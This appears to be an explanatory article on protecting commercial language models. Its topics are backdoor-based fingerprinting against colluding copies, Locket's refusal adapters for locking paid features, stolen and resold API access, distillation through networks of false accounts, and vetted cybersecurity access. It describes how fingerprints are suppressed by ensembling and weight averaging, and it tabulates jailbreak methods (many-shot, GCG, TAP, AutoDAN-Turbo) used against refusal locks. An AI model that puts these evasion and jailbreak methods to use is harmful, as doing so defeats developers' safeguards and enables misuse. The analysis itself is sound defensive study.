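The defence depends on the last row, which counts the fingerprints that all three colluding copies share, about M · p³ = 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29. Even a coalition that refuses to answer whenever its copies disagree will give about 29 secret responses, and each colluder gets a point for each. An innocent copy holds each of those fingerprints with probability 0.243, so it gets about seven points. Even the highest-scoring of the 2,045 innocent copies would almost never reach 20.

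A coalition can evade detection slightly better by also giving some secret responses that only one member holds, spread evenly among its members. Innocent copies then gain points faster relative to each colluder. Of the strategies Nasery and colleagues tested, this was the hardest to detect, but the developer still identified a colluder almost every time once M reached about 2,048.

They also prove that the defence works against the worst possible strategy for a coalition of up to K out of N copies, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of fingerprints is

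M = O(2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ))

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, not SecNeuron's accuracy threshold. The requirement grows slowly with the number of copies, N, because N appears only inside the logarithm. It grows much faster with the size of the coalition, because the factor before the logarithm is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 16,384 for four.

The factor grows so quickly because the proof sets p to 1/(2K), so the chance that all K colluders hold a given fingerprint is only 1/(2K)^K. With its constants filled in for 2,048 copies and a 1% chance of failure, the proof requires about 33,500 fingerprints in total against three colluders, or 5,600 per copy. Against four, it requires about 847,000, or 106,000 per copy, more than four times as many as Nasery and colleagues put into Llama. The test with three colluders needed far fewer fingerprints than the proof requires, so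 the defence might also hold against four, but the proof does not establish this for a practical number of fingerprints.

Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because running K copies costs K times as much as running one. This is reasonable for a commercial service with thin margins, but a coalition might compare its copies only long enough to produce training data for one clean model, and then run that model alone. Nasery and colleagues leave attacks that combine collusion with further training to future work.

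The proof also guarantees only that the developer finds one colluder. If the publisher and the software firm run a service together, the developer may identify the publisher and never learn that the firm was involved.

### Bringing in other models

The proof assumes that when all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the coalition gives it too. A coalition can't break this rule at random without ruining its own service, since its copies agree on most ordinary prompts, but it can break the rule selectively by adding a model from another developer. That model has none of the fingerprints, so its answer will usually differ from a secret response that every stolen copy gives.

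Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, tested such mixtures by combining three different language models at a time. In one attack, each model lists its 20 most likely next tokens. The software normally keeps only the tokens that appear on at least two lists, then chooses the one with the highest average probability. The tokens of one model's secret response rarely appear on the other models' lists. This attack suppressed every secret response for all three fingerprinting methods they tested, and the combined models did at least as well on ordinary tasks as the best single model.

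In their other attack, each model votes for the most natural of the other models' answers, and the answer with the most votes is used. This suppressed an average of 78% to 100% of the secret responses, depending on the fingerprinting method. Further training on ordinary instructions removed none of them.

Fu and colleagues did not test the fingerprints designed by Nasery and colleagues. These might resist the first attack better because their secret responses are fairly likely continuations, which other models may also list among their top 20. If so, the filter would keep them, and a stolen copy that was confident enough could still outvote the others. However, Fu and colleagues used only one copy of each model, and a coalition with several copies from one developer could compare those as well.

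Some coalitions prefer to merge their copies into a single model by averaging the weights, which takes almost no computation and avoids running several models. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging defeats existing fingerprints for image generators while preserving image quality. Their defence rearranges, rescales and flips the signs of some weights differently in each copy, which leaves each copy's own output unchanged but makes the merged model useless.

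Averaging then fails, as a small example shows. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. In one copy, a = 2 and b = 3, and in another, a = −2 and b = −3. Both copies multiply the input by 6, but their average has a = 0 and b = 0, so it always produces zero. When Fei and colleagues averaged two copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 23 to 79. With unmerged copies, their method read fingerprints from the generated images with more than 99.5% accuracy.

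A developer could try something similar with a language model by reordering the neurons within each layer differently for every customer. But two customers whose copies are otherwise nearly identical might match up the neurons before averaging their weights, much as ArrowMatch matches disguised weights to a public model. They could also compare the two copies' answers without averaging the weights, which this defence does not prevent.

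## Hosted models, where accounts replace keys

If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, customers have no copies to retrain, merge or give away. The hospital, the software firm and the publisher each log in to an account, send prompts and receive answers. The developer can withdraw Health from the hospital by changing an entry in its own records. It can also log prompts and notice when someone using a medical account starts asking for software.

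The hospital gives up some privacy in exchange, because its prompts leave its own machines. The developer is still vulnerable, because anyone who logs in as the hospital gets whatever the hospital has paid for, and any customer can save the model's answers and train another model on them.

### How Locket locks a feature

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, designed a lock for a company that offers a basic chatbot free and charges separately for features such as mathematics or programming. They set four requirements:

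- Effectiveness: the model refuses requests for features the customer has not paid for.
- Utility: the features the customer has paid for work as well as they did before.
- Robustness: clever prompts and other people's credentials do not get round the lock.
- Scalability: the lock works for many features and many customers.

For each feature, the developer trains an adapter, a set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. Each adapter is less than 2% of the model's size. When the hospital logs in, the server looks up its permissions and attaches the adapters for the features the hospital hasn't bought. This takes about a second per session and doesn't slow down the answers.

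To train an adapter, He and colleagues take prompts x that need the feature and pair each with a refusal, c, and a correct answer, r. Training reduces this quantity:

−log π(c | x, δ) − log(1 − π(r | x, δ))

Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular reply, and δ is a small change to the model's activations, the numbers passed between layers. The quantity is small when the refusal is likely and the answer is unlikely. Before updating the adapter, the software searches for the change, up to a fixed size, that does most to make the model answer. It then trains the adapter so that the model refuses despite that change.

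This is called latent adversarial training. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a refusal, also has to change the activations to work. An adapter that withstands the worst small changes to them may therefore withstand jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. A second term in the training objective penalises the adapter for altering the model's replies to ordinary conversation.

Most customers will lack several features, so the server has to combine adapters. When He and colleagues simply added them together, the model refused every prompt with "Sorry, sorry", because each adapter pushes the model towards refusing and the effects add up.

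Their solution is to limit the spectral norm of the combined adapter. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most that it can stretch any list of numbers it multiplies. In each layer, the limit is

τ · (the largest spectral norm of any single adapter)

where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the combined adapter exceeds the limit, the software scales it down. Suppose three adapters have norms of 3, 2 and 2 and all push in the same direction, so that their sum has a norm of 7. With τ at 0.8, the limit is 2.4, and the software multiplies the sum by 2.4/7, or about 0.34. Each adapter then acts at about a third of its original strength, which suggests that a lock may weaken as the developer adds others.

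The best τ also depends on which features the developer locks. He and colleagues reject training a separate model for every combination, because N features have 2^N − 1 combinations. But they chose τ separately for nearly every combination they tested. Choosing τ takes much less compute than training a model, but eight features would still give 255 combinations to check. They also chose τ using 100 examples from each test set, so their results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

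### What the tests measured

He and colleagues tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The features were mathematics, writing SQL database queries, summarising conversations, and general knowledge. The models scored zero on every locked feature, whether one or all four were locked.

He and colleagues report that the other features lost at most 7%, by which they mean percentage points. In the worst case, locking SQL and general knowledge in Llama 3 8B reduced its mathematics score from 28% to 21%, so it lost a quarter of its correct answers. They attribute this to mathematical questions in the general-knowledge test. Customers who had paid for mathematics would notice the loss regardless of its cause.

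Password locks worked much less well when several features were locked. A DeepSeek model scored zero in mathematics when only mathematics was locked. When He and colleagues locked SQL as well, its mathematics score rose to 35%, close to the unlocked model's 40%, because the second round of training had largely undone the first. Locket avoids this by training each adapter separately and leaving the original weights unchanged.

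Locket becomes less reliable when about six features are locked. He and colleagues split general knowledge into subjects and locked more of them one by one. With six features locked, the DeepSeek model still answered 12% of history questions correctly, compared with 54% when unlocked. If it was still 54% accurate on the questions it answered, it was answering more than a fifth of the history questions. With seven locked, its score in philosophy, which was still unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%.

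The most impressive results concern jailbreaks. The table gives the range of jailbreak success rates across all the models and features the researchers tested, for Locket and for a password lock they trained themselves.

| Attack | How it works | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Puts examples of answered questions in the prompt | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG | Changes the prompt piece by piece, using a copy of the locked model as a guide | 25–87% | 1–3% |
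| TAP | Has another language model write prompts and refine the best | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Has a language model collect and reuse successful strategies | 68–97% | 3–5% |

However, He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked refusal words such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "unable". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a reply that apologises and then solves the problem as a failure. The second mistake is more worrying because Locket trains the model on a fixed refusal that begins with "Sorry". He and colleagues had the correct answers to their test questions, so they could have measured how many the model got right under attack.

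They also ran the attacks on models with only one locked feature, and regard this as the attacker's best case because a prompt that defeats one lock tends to work when there are others. But the limit on the combined adapter may weaken each lock when there are several, so a customer on the free plan, with every paid feature locked, might find it easier to jailbreak the model than these tests suggest. The attacks were also fairly brief, and for mathematics the "many-shot" attack used no more than eight examples.

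A 5% success rate would hardly matter to a company selling mathematics, since few customers would put up with 20 attempts per answer. It matters more if the locked feature is writing malware, because one success may be enough. The developer can at least see the failed attempts and close the account.

The lock also depends on nobody else getting the weights. Refusal leaves the ability in place, so a thief who copied the model from the server could run it without the adapters. A developer that lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers would also have to prevent them from training the refusals away.

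A developer could also lock a hosted model with an input filter that blocks requests for unpaid features. He and colleagues dismiss this approach without testing it, arguing that every combination of features would need its own filter. This objection seems weak, because the developer could train one filter per feature and run only the filters for features the customer has not paid for.

### Sharing a login

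He and colleagues list resistance to credential sharing among Locket's advantages over password locks. They define the threat narrowly, as an attacker who guesses a password or extracts it from the model and then passes it on. Locket has no password in the model, so no test is needed to show that it resists this attack.

But Locket assumes that the developer can already identify its customers. In practice, the developer does this with a login or an API key, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The publisher can give either to the fourth party as easily as it could email a decryption key. The server then attaches the publisher's adapters for anyone who uses the publisher's account.

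Moving the credential from the prompt to the account still helps. The developer can cancel a login at once, limit how much an account uses, and look into an account that is active in two countries on the same day. It would have to retrain a model to change a password trained into it.

The publisher and the software firm can still pool Story and Code by sending each request to whichever account has permission for it. But because the weights stay on the server, they cannot merge partly unlocked models to get closer to Health, as SecNeuron's customers might. They could instead try to jailbreak the lock on Health, spreading their attempts over both accounts to attract less attention.

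### Stolen and resold access

Criminals have made a business of using other people's accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a warning from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant, based on investigations at several cloud and model providers. Attackers stole credentials or took over sessions at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport, and in some cases ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, attackers also use the stolen access to run proxy services that pass on other people's requests.

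*Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes the market for such access, based on a study by the login company Okta. Sellers offered it at discounts of up to 70% to 90%. The most common method of obtaining it was malware that copies API keys and session tokens from a victim's browser. A session token proves that somebody has already logged in, so a thief who has one needs neither the password nor a second login check.

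Okta examined one collection of data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and posted on the messaging service Telegram. The collection contained thousands of tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so the number of tokens is not the number of stolen model accounts.

Session tokens would be a particular problem for Locket, which attaches its adapters once, at login. A thief who takes over the hospital's session gets a model that the server has already set up for the hospital. For the same reason, withdrawing a permission may have no effect until the session ends or the developer closes it.

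The attacker resembles the fourth party but logs in as a paying customer. A feature lock would restrict the thief to what the victim had bought. Someone who stole the hospital's login could run up a large bill asking medical questions but would have to jailbreak the model to make it write malware. This protection depends on how narrowly the developer grants permissions, and a thief who stole a company's ordinary general-purpose account would have access to everything.

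Some thieves want the model for attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Bitsight on an automated hacking tool that is sold on criminal forums and runs on stolen keys. A lock on cyberattack skills might have made those keys much less useful to the tool's buyers.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers' costs have fallen because they can combine ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software was originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and judged that good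 security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The NCSC's two sources of models need different protection. A reseller's customers are in the fourth party's position, and a lock on the hosted model could limit them if the resold accounts lacked permission for offensive security work. An attacker who downloads an open model can run it without contacting its developer, so only a lock built into the file before release could limit them, and it would have to survive retraining.

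Attackers can also use a hosted model without an account if its operator has left it open. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Encrypting the model file, as SecNeuron does, would not have protected the victims once they had unlocked it and left the running model open to outsiders, so they needed a working login more than encryption.

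### Networks of false accounts

An attacker who wants to copy a model's abilities can open new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude to improve their own models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
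|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, control of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It found that the companies had bought access from proxy services, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

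Anthropic competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, but its evidence is fairly specific and includes request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded at the time of publication. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

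Limits on individual accounts would have done little, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts. It has since built tools to detect such patterns, passed technical details to other companies, and tightened checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited.

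These networks are coalitions in that they pooled accounts, but they did not need to combine different permissions. Their operators wanted programming and reasoning, which ordinary customers can use, so a feature lock would mainly have raised the price. An extra charge of $100 per account for Code would have cost the owners of 24,000 accounts $2.4 million, though they could have paid less by using fewer accounts more heavily. A lock would have hindered them more if the developer had sold Code only to customers whose identity it had checked.

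The developer also cannot take back answers that a network has already collected. Closing an account stops further answers, but the attacker can keep training on the saved ones. Withdrawing permission is therefore much less useful against this attacker than against the hospital with a lapsed licence.

### Vetted access

Anthropic has restricted its models' strongest cybersecurity abilities to users it selects. It began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that new members had to meet security criteria. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic said a wider release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

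SiliconANGLE (2026) relates a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

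Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, which does not confirm that the access took place. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

If this description is accurate, the main attacker was an insider who shared valid access with the rest of the group. A lock could have helped if the server attached every refusal adapter unless an account had explicit permission. The group would then have reached a model that refused cyberattack requests, even at the right address. But if the contractor's systems already had full permission, the group would have had it too.

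By November 2026, Anthropic had an arrangement much closer to Locket's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. As in a task-by-task lock, one set of weights serves customers with different permissions.

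Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help someone exploit it. Security workers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users versions with less restrictive blocking classifiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals such as independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, while penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent) requires Red Team Access.

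LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which users accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, and suggests that customers who normally have nothing stored set up a separate workspace. Some defenders may find data retention hard to accept, since their prompts could describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems.

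The programme also deals with stolen credentials more directly than Locket does. According to the Korean post, Defense Access users have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing (the use of fake websites to trick people into revealing their credentials). A thief would then have no API key to copy from a vetted user's browser and would find it harder to impersonate the user, but malware could still steal a session token after the user logs in.

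Vetting helps against attackers who can get around ordinary account controls. A proxy service can open 20,000 accounts with false details far more easily than it can invent 20,000 security companies that pass an inspection. But if a vetted customer turns malicious, the developer has already relaxed the safeguards for that account and has to recognise the misuse in its logs, where an attack on somebody else's system may look much like an authorised test.
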